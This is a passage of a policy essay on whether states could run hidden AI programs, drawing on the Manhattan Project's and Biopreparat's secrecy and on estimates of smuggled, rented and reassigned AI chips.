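Soviet physicists made another discovery without the help of spies. In 1940, the young Leningrad physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them. To rule out cosmic rays as the cause, they repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*.

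After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Flyorov volunteered for the army and became a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he followed new research on uranium in his spare time. Foreign journals had regularly published articles on fission before the war, but now they published none. The bookseller Ptak also lists the lack of response from American physicists to Flyorov's own discovery as a clue. Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret because foreign countries were trying to build an atomic bomb.

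In early 1939, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to withhold their fission results when he wrote to a rival group in Paris, as Physics Today recounts. Other physicists later went along. The Berkeley team that discovered plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*. Withholding the papers protected their contents, but the physicists could not hide that papers had stopped appearing in an active field.

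Flyorov wrote to Kurchatov, to the government's science commissioner, Sergei Kaftanov, and in April 1942 to Stalin. On September 28, Stalin signed an order to resume work on uranium and report on whether a bomb was possible. Kaftanov later recalled the letters as one of the essential reasons for the order, but he was one of the recipients, and he published his recollections more than forty years later. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb effort, was more doubtful when he reviewed Holloway's history for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He noted that Soviet intelligence already had the British report, along with information about a German project. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, likewise credit the intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Flyorov's inference was excellent, but Stalin might well have started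 the program without it.

The missing papers could have had an innocent explanation. Soviet physicists had mostly stopped nuclear research because they were busy with other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. Ptak suggests that Americans also had a political reason to ignore a Soviet paper in 1940, when Stalin had a pact with Hitler. Even by reading the silence correctly, Flyorov could not tell how big the American program was, where it was or how close it was to a bomb, and the Soviets needed spies to find out.

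Other people worked out parts of the secret from public knowledge. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but according to Wellerstein, the visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might have. A year earlier, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline," a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium 235 bomb. Army agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, and found that the details came from published science. By Campbell's own account, he persuaded the agents to let him keep printing such stories by arguing that readers would notice if the stories stopped.

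### What the secrecy cost

Groves wanted strict compartmentalization at Los Alamos too, in a form Wellerstein calls "stifling." Most of the scientists there wanted to discuss everything, because one group's work could hold the solution to another's problem. In June 1943 the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out rules meant as a compromise. These probably also helped Fuchs spy, because they let scientists talk across groups.

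Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. He could explain the danger only after the Army agreed to let them know more about what they were handling.

Security checks nearly kept out some of the people the project needed. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists in fission research, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. He argued that a scientist who might be a security risk was safer inside the project, under an oath and observation, than outside it with nothing to stop him talking. He added that if a bomb began to look practical, it might be wise to bring in "practically every physicist in the country"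 who knew the subject.

The remote sites, which the Army had chosen partly for secrecy and partly for safety, were hard to staff. At Hanford, according to Wellerstein, an average of 20 percent of construction workers left each month, with about three resigning for every one fired. Some resigned because they had fallen ill or found another job, and others because they disliked the conditions. The project could keep going despite this turnover because most of its jobs took little special knowledge, but an AI laboratory that lost researchers at anything like that rate would soon be unable to function.

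### How far the comparison with AI holds

Epoch AI's estimate of $32 billion for the Abilene data center is close to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. The sense of urgency is also similar, with China now seen as the rival that Germany was in 1942. But an AI program needs far fewer workers, about 3,000 in Abilene's case, which should make it easier to hide. The advantage may be smaller than the difference in workforce implies, because the Manhattan Project's worst leaks came from a few people who understood the work, most of them at the smallest of the three main sites. A hidden AI program would also have such people.

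In 1942 the United States had powers that it lacks in peacetime. It seized land, opened mail and got the press to keep quiet. According to the official history, secrecy also depended largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front (FAS quotes the passage). The government had to keep the secret for only about three years. Within days of Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, an account of the project that Soviet scientists found useful. Hiding an American AI program for a decade in peacetime would be much harder. Peacetime would be less of a handicap for China's government, which censors the press and directs companies even then. Both countries would also have to hide their programs from commercial satellites, which did not exist in 1943.

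There was also no civilian atomic industry competing for physicists, so Bush could imagine bringing nearly everyone with the right background into the government's project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who expects that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. But today's AI industry gives a hidden program cover that Groves never had. Thousands of ordinary firms buy chips and build data centers, and companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a few missing papers would stand out less than they did to Flyorov. Rivals also don't need a spy to learn that powerful AI is possible, whereas in 1942 the British report persuaded Kurchatov that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought.

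The largest difference may be that someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, which took them four years from Hiroshima even as a crash program. AI Frontiers notes that anyone with unrestricted access to the weights could trivially copy them. Sella Nevo, who led a study on protecting model weights at the research organization RAND, told the magazine that most laboratory staff don't need to read the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group. Los Alamos couldn't protect the bomb from Fuchs this way, because he had to understand it to help design it. AI researchers would likewise have to know the training methods, and they could carry those out in their heads.

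## How Biopreparat hid a weapons program behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union hid a weapons program in peacetime for much longer than the about three years that the Manhattan Project had to stay secret in wartime. In 1974 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that made vaccines and antibiotics but also developed biological weapons, which the country had promised by treaty to give up. Western governments suspected something, but they didn't learn how big the program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

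Historians still depend largely on what such people have told them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that all the Soviet documents on the offensive program remain classified, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions. He and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former employees for the fullest history of the program, published in 2012. According to Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two historians call the picture incomplete because the few primary sources are often flawed.

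### What Biopreparat was

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It was massively expanding its own program at the time, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet military had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s it had a large nuclear arsenal and had lost some of its interest in biological weapons.

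The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov revived that interest. He was one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, and Zilinskas thinks he saw a weapons program as the only quick way to get money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, but several of the scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov cared more about funding and influence than about weapons.

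Soviet leaders approved the new weapons program in 1971 and ordered a civilian cover for it in 1973. Biopreparat was founded in April 1974. It employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people at five main research institutes, three pilot plants, five production plants and several design offices. By 1988 it had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities.

About 30,000 of these people worked on weapons, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* by Smithson, who visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists. The military had its own laboratories, and the agriculture and health ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part in the program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas put the whole program's staff at 65,000.

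### How the cover worked

Biopreparat did real civilian work: many of its facilities made medicines and veterinary products, some for export, and by the late 1980s the agency controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became its first deputy director in 1988, both helped run the weapons program and dealt with Western drug companies.

The buildings were plausible too, because their equipment was *dual-use*, meaning that it serves civilian and military purposes equally well. Drug companies, dairies and breweries all use fermenters, for example, which are tanks in which microbes multiply. Smithson writes that biological weapons facilities have few outward signs for satellites to pick up, and that telling peaceful from military work is barely easier from inside. Some Soviet plants were even harder to judge. Since the late 1950s the government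 had built factories, such as those at Berdsk and Omutninsk, that made civilian products in peacetime and could switch to weapons in a war. Before such a switch, an inspector could have searched the entire plant without finding any weapons.

The treaty was little help because it has no inspections and bans microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that something therefore counts as a biological weapon only if its owner's lawyers can't think of another excuse for having it.

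Biopreparat also deceived its own staff. Most recruits came from the best universities and thought they were taking ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease. They found it odd that they weren't allowed to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories. Smithson describes four levels of access, and scientists signed secrecy agreements at each one. At the second level, officials told them that the work was military but purely defensive, because the United States had an aggressive program. They didn't learn that they were developing weapons until the third level. At the fourth, they got details of particular weapons and learned how some of the projects fitted together. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute.

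The story about the United States was false. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, the suspicion in Moscow was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and quietly moved the work into universities and companies, which was very close to what the Soviet Union was about to do itself. He thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known the suspicion was false, but many military scientists and planners may have believed it.

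### What outsiders knew

The outside world had known for decades that the Soviet Union was interested in biological weapons. In 1938 its defense minister, Kliment Voroshilov, declared the country "fully prepared" to use them against any aggressor that used them first. The Kremlin considered his statement a gross indiscretion. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked at military facilities, and in 1945 two of these officers told the Americans what they had learned. Zilinskas says some of the information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile.

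The CIA's 1969 view of Soviet biological weapons may have been roughly right at the time and badly out of date a few years later. The CIA believed that the Soviet military was skeptical about the weapons, had some ability to retaliate with them, and would be very reluctant to use them first. Smithson calls this far off the mark, citing war plans that assigned smallpox and plague to missiles aimed at cities. But the details she gives of those plans come from the late 1980s, and she also writes that Soviet leaders had begun to consider biological weapons less important by the late 1960s.

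The first strong evidence of a violation came from an accident. On April 2, 1979, or during the following night, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military base in the closed city of Sverdlovsk, after the filtering of exhaust air failed. At least 68 people died. One of the worst-hit places was a ceramics factory south of the base, where the ventilation drew in outside air and blew some of it onto the workers. Ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist told doctors at local hospitals that the cause was contaminated meat.

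The news reached the West in January 1980 through a small magazine that Russian emigrants published in Frankfurt. In March the US Defense Intelligence Agency compiled the accounts of four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician, who had learned from colleagues that patients' symptoms did not fit anthrax from food or from a cut in the skin. The informants also said the authorities had restricted funerals and covered parts of the base with new asphalt. They mentioned a loud bang at the base, and the magazine reported an explosion. Later accounts blame a faulty filter, which would not require an explosion, but the informants were right that anthrax had escaped from the base.

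The Soviet story was believable because people do catch anthrax from infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent four days in Moscow in 1986 interviewing senior health officials and concluded that their explanation was plausible and consistent with what doctors knew about the disease. He could not check it in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team then visited the families of the dead and asked where each victim had been at the time. The victims' homes formed no clear pattern, but the places where they had been during working hours lay directly downwind of the base.

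This settled where the anthrax had come from. The bacteria themselves would have been much weaker evidence, because other researchers who pieced together the genome of the Sverdlovsk strain from preserved tissue in 2016 found no sign that anyone had engineered it. The accident exposed very little of the program. Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defense, so someone who had guessed the truth about Sverdlovsk in 1980 still had no reason to suspect a pharmaceutical agency.

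Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, revealed that connection when he defected to Britain in 1989. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but other accounts say October.) He described a program far larger than Western governments had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush used his testimony to press Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to let foreign experts see the facilities.

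The experts toured four sites in 1991. By then they knew where to go and what to look for, but their hosts denied everything. The large production tanks were clean and sterile, and the laboratories had been stripped of their equipment. The tanks were suspicious, since a country that makes only vaccines has little need of them, but they didn't prove that anyone had made weapons there. Petrovsky had a similar problem in 1972, when he toured a program that really had ended but couldn't confirm this from the empty rooms.

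Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed what Pasechnik had said. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted publicly that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. The CIA and the Defense Department thought Alibek exaggerated how much the program could produce. But American officials later visited the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, as part of a program to secure old Soviet weapons sites. According to Smithson, they found that one building held ten fermenters, each four stories high, and could have made 300 tons of anthrax in ten months.

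The secret held well even at the top of the Soviet military. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners about strategy. Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and found neither "biology" nor "biological", although Pasechnik had defected before the interviews began. Under Vladimir Putin, high-level Russian officials are again claiming that the program was defensive.

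Biopreparat's existence was never secret, and by 1980 the West suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But the civilian cover hid the program's size and the institutes' purpose for about fifteen years. Satellites revealed little about either. Outsiders learned most from a few doctors and, later, from scientists who had worked inside the program.

### What secrecy cost the program

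The methods that kept the program secret also hindered its science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a country can gather all the information and expertise it needs for a biological weapon and still fail to make one. Much of the necessary skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people cannot fully write down and have to pass on by working together. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her 2014 book of the same name.

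Tacit knowledge matters most when a program moves from the laboratory to the factory. Microbes that grow well in a flask may die or lose their useful properties in a large tank, and the protocol has to change each time the quantity increases. The scientists who developed the strain therefore need to work with the engineers who run the tanks. Soviet officials minimized links between facilities so that nobody would know too much, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this caused severe problems when plants tried to increase production. She estimates that the program cost $35 billion over about sixty years, and concludes that secrecy "dramatically" raised its cost and made the results worse.

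She gives two main pieces of evidence that the program underperformed. By the 1960s the Soviets had achieved about as much as the Americans, despite a twenty-year head start. Then, during the two decades when they were violating the treaty, they spent enormous sums on genetically engineered microbes and failed to turn them into weapons.

The comparison from the 1960s is weak evidence of how much hiding from a treaty harms a program, because there was no such treaty yet. It may better reflect the state of Soviet biology, which had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, a favorite of Stalin's who rejected genetics and helped destroy the careers of scientists who disagreed. The American program was also a disappointment. In 27 years it never produced a weapon the military wanted, mainly because the work was poorly coordinated and had a low priority. A program can evidently fail in these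 ways even when it has no treaty violation to hide.

Scholars who reviewed the book for Eden and colleagues admired it but doubted parts of this argument. Hymans asked how the program accomplished anything if it was so badly organized. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, thought a program with so many problems was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that some capable directors had made progress in spite of the system, but that fragmentation kept their advances from spreading to other facilities. She also listed political interference, bad management and economic shortages alongside secrecy, and said no single cause explained the outcome.

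Smithson thinks the program achieved more. She writes that Soviet scientists put antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons, which contradicts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that engineered microbes never became weapons. She also writes that the scientists didn't get as far as producing the most novel agents because their funding collapsed in 1991. Smithson relies heavily on Alibek and other former insiders, who may have had reason to exaggerate their work, and the documents that could settle the matter are still classified.

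Secrecy very probably slowed the program down, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from the other problems in Soviet science. Despite its inefficiency, the program was still very dangerous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that the Soviet Union developed and tested working biological weapons of the older kind, which could have killed enormous numbers of people.

### Fermenters and data centers

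A data center is at least as dual-use as a fermenter. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a model for breaking into military networks. A plant that switches from vaccines to weapons has to change its microbes and much of its processing, and it may leave contamination, which is why the Soviets had to sterilize their tanks before visitors came. A data center only has to load different software. An AI front organization could therefore copy much of what Biopreparat did by selling real services, hiring people for ordinary research, and telling anyone who became suspicious that the work was defensive. The claim of defensive work would be partly true, since a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software can also find them in one's own.

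The best argument that such a front would be easier to catch is that Biopreparat needed nothing as scarce as an advanced AI chip. Microbes come from nature or from culture collections, and many ordinary industries use fermenters. Tracking supplies, as Scher and Thiergart propose for AI chips, would probably have revealed much less about Biopreparat.

Iraq shows both the promise and the limits of such tracking. Smithson describes how Saddam Hussein's government imported 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which microbes grow, by claiming they were for health ministry facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had more access to Iraqi sites than any foreigner ever had to Soviet ones, and they eventually forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Only about 500 people had worked on the Iraqi program, less than a hundredth of the Soviet number, so smaller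 programs are not necessarily harder to expose. But large purchases of chips are easier to explain away than large purchases of growth media, because a cloud-computing company can find a believable use for almost any number of chips, while hospitals need only a limited amount of media.

Biological weapons also cost far less than advanced AI. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, reportedly considered them very cheap compared with other arms. The Soviet Union spent $35 billion on them over sixty years, which, without adjusting for inflation, is only slightly more than the estimated cost of one AI data center in Abilene. A front organization in AI would have to explain far more money and electricity than one that makes vaccines.

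An AI program is also less likely to be exposed by an accident like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed workers at a neighboring factory. A model on an isolated network cannot escape through the air and kill people nearby. But if the state uses the model for hacking, the victims may find traces of the attack and wonder what carried it out.

The Soviet Union had unusual power over the people who knew about the program. Biopreparat's scientists lived under constant KGB surveillance, many of them in closed cities that were missing from maps, and only a trusted few could travel abroad. Those who objected to the work had no free press or independent legislature to turn to, and felt they couldn't quit. Even so, one of the trusted few was enough to expose the program. China could impose some of these controls on its AI researchers more easily than the United States could.

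Compartmentalization would probably do less damage to AI than it did to biology. Programmers can copy code and weights exactly, and a model's behavior doesn't depend on the water at a new site. But moving from small experiments to large training runs is AI's version of the step from flask to factory. When a method fails at the larger scale, the people who devised it may need to work with the people running the chips to find out why. A secret institute that kept these groups apart could waste months of computing time on mistakes that a conversation would have prevented. A state that took over a company's finished model would avoid most of this problem, because the company's staff could have talked freely while building it.

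## How many AI chips a hidden program could obtain

Advanced chips are the scarcest resource a hidden AI program needs, because very few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) predicts that developers will depend even more on computing power as their systems learn to do more kinds of work.

Nvidia designs most AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates *packaging*, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. A hidden program must therefore get its chips from a factory that outsiders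 know about, and the state has to hide where they go.

A state might smuggle chips in, take them from its own manufacturers, rent them abroad, or reassign chips that its companies already own. Smuggling and renting matter mostly to China, because American export controls limit what Chinese firms may buy. The US government has little need to do either, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

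### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at both points.

The first estimate is based on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for most of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or around 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it imported, a gap equivalent to 111,000 H100e.

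The analysts then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. They assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. They also lowered the estimate to account for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. A simulation that drew many random values for each uncertain number gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

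The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Many sold a few dozen chips a month, while others described orders of hundreds or thousands. This method gave about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range. The published figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the one based on indictments.

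The two results are close, but each depends on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Smuggling is a minor source of China's AI computing power if investigators have found most of it, but it may have supplied most of that power if they have found only a tenth. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 452,000 H100e had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, and news of the Supermicro case alone raised its median estimate of smuggling during 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

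Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched procurement, customs and corporate records and found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap suggests that the trade may be much larger than the records C4ADS found, but it doesn't show which servers were involved or who bought them.

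These estimates cover the whole market, and a secret state stock would be at most part of it. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and dealers look for ordinary commercial customers. A state that wanted several hundred thousand chips for one program would have to buy them from many sellers or smuggle them in bulk, and large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to prompt an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

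Authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai openly approved data centers that were to hold more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, about 80,500 of them at one state-owned site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The approvals show an intention to obtain the chips but not that they arrived.

### Chips made at home or rented abroad

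ChinaTalk tried to count every route by which Chinese organizations get computing power:

| Route | ChinaTalk's median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backward from what China's AI models need also arrived at about 2.8 million, though both estimates are very uncertain.

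Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e. A Chinese program could probably hide these chips from Washington more easily than any others, because no foreign dealer or customs officer handles the finished chips. But the parts have often come from abroad, so foreign suppliers' records give some indication of how many chips Huawei could have built. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled memory and *dies*, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors, before export controls took effect. TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules. The 904,000 H100e figure may overstate what the Chinese chips can do, because it is unclear how well they perform in practice.

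When a hidden program rents chips, the hardware stays in someone else's name. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that renting was legal under American law as of May 2026, even when the chips were in the United States. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or around 37,000 H100e, from a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the government control such rentals.

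Rented chips seem useful for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of network delays between China and the data centers, but the chips in a training run mainly need to communicate quickly with each other. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

The bigger problem for a hidden program is the cloud company that rents it the chips. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to, and American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from US providers. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States. A program that ran on rented chips might escape the notice of researchers who count hardware, but it would be exposed to US intelligence, which it would most want to avoid.

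### Untraced chips are not hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million unaccounted for. These figures are actually H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power, and not counts of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, and ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips someone would have to find therefore depends on the model. A million H100e could be about 400,000 B200s, or nearly seven million H20s, the weaker model that Nvidia designed for China.

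A "traced" chip is one that a company very probably bought; nobody followed the hardware itself. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia says its largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI used financial analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, then checked the result against what those companies spend on equipment.

Of the remaining 4.5 million H100e, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says "everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud firms, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. These owners' chips are untraced mainly because nobody has published a full breakdown, and few of the owners are hiding anything.

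*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that more research could trace much of the 4.5 million, but that about a million would still be unaccounted for. It derives its upper limit on the largest hidden cluster from that million. The limit is quite rough, partly because the world total is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it misses about 200,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division. The limit also doesn't apply to what a state could do with chips whose owner is known, because Epoch AI records who owns the chips but not who uses them.

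### How far behind a small stock would leave the program

The smuggling record is a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before an agreement like *Plan A*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Without the 282,000 in known allegations, the share is a little under 2 percent, slightly above the top of that range. But many smugglers brought those chips in for many customers, while a hidden program would have to get its chips past a government competently enforcing an agreement. A figure near 1 percent therefore seems plausible, though it could easily be too low if enforcement were as patchy as it has been.

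In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, of which roughly half goes to AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as much hardware for research. The hidden project can still advance without new chips, because better algorithms let the same hardware do more. A simple formula gives the time it needs to reach the level that the open projects have today:

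years = ln(hardware gap) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in algorithms)

If algorithms improve threefold a year, this is ln(200) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.8 years. If they improve tenfold, it is about 2.3 years.

The formula assumes that a model's capability depends only on hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It also assumes that the hidden program starts with the best algorithms of the day, gets every later improvement immediately, and neither gains nor loses chips. If the open projects doubled their hardware every year, after 4.8 years they would have more than 5,000 times as much as the hidden program. The calculation therefore shows when a hidden program could do something that is possible today, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and not when it could match the open projects.

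The assumption about immediate access to new algorithms matters most. Suppose that only half of the progress reaches the hidden project, so that a threefold yearly improvement becomes one of about 1.7-fold (the square root of three), and a tenfold improvement becomes about 3.2-fold. The waiting time then doubles:

| Share of algorithmic progress that reaches the hidden project | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
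|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Half | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| A quarter | 19.3 | 9.2 |

Whether a state could hide 500,000 H100e or 1.5 million matters less than how quickly it would learn what everyone else has discovered. When algorithms improve threefold a year, tripling a project's stock of chips saves exactly one year. Across the AI Futures Project's whole range, from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's computing power, the time needed falls only from 5.7 years to 3.3.

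This is why *Plan A* holds back work on algorithms. It also requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project would get new ideas as soon as anyone had them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage of the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. The scenario calls this breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert projects. In the simple formula, a 200-fold gap takes more than ten years to close only if the improvement that reaches the hidden project is less than about 1.7-fold a year. The group's own figure of more than a decade comes from a more detailed model and is for a more distant goal, an intelligence explosion.

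A paper can describe a new architecture or training method, but according to the scenario, huge libraries of practice tasks, software written for particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale do not spread so easily. A project with 500,000 H100e might read about a large-scale method and be unable to use it. But it could shorten the delay by distilling the open projects' models, if it had access to them.

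### Chips that a state's companies already hold

The 200-fold handicap might disappear for a state that faced no inspections and secretly reassigned chips that its companies openly own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. A hidden program could match these companies' research and training with fewer chips, because it has no users to serve. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve users, which left about 870,000 H100e for research and training.

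Suppose Beijing had quietly taken half of the 1.12 million H100e that its companies had bought legally or from Huawei. The program would have had 560,000, and OpenAI would have had about 1.6 times as much computing power for research. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that gap takes about five months to close. This may understate the gap, because many of the Chinese chips are H20s or Huawei models that are weaker in practice than their H100e rating. The program would also need a growing supply of chips, since OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Still, a program that is months behind, or even a year or two, is in a very different position from one that is 200 times smaller than its rival.

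An American program would have more chips to draw on. Google alone owned around 5 million H100e, and it doesn't disclose how it divides them among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its own products, so Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. The AI Futures Project's median hidden project has 1.5 million H100e, which is no more than the difference between those two figures. Outside analysts could therefore miss it, although many people at Google would have to know that the chips were being used elsewhere.

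Company accounts might sometimes reveal such a program. Epoch AI checked its count of CoreWeave's chips, which the company rents out, by estimating what they should have earned in 2025 at market prices. It estimated $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion. If a company like this lent a third of its chips to the state for free, its revenue would fall well short of the estimate, but if the state paid the usual rent, the accounts would look normal.

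China's companies are already short of computing power, so taking enough chips away from their paying customers would make their products slower or delay their next models. Rivals could notice the delay, but they would struggle to tell it apart from the effects of export controls.

A physical audit would settle much of the dispute over quantities. Auditors could draw a random sample of serial numbers from the manufacturers' records and ask the registered owners to show them the chips. The share missing would replace the detection rate that Epoch AI had to take from studies of other crimes. ChinaTalk wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers, which would reduce the uncertainty about rented chips. Neither measure would show how owners use the chips they still have, so a program using reassigned chips could go undetected.

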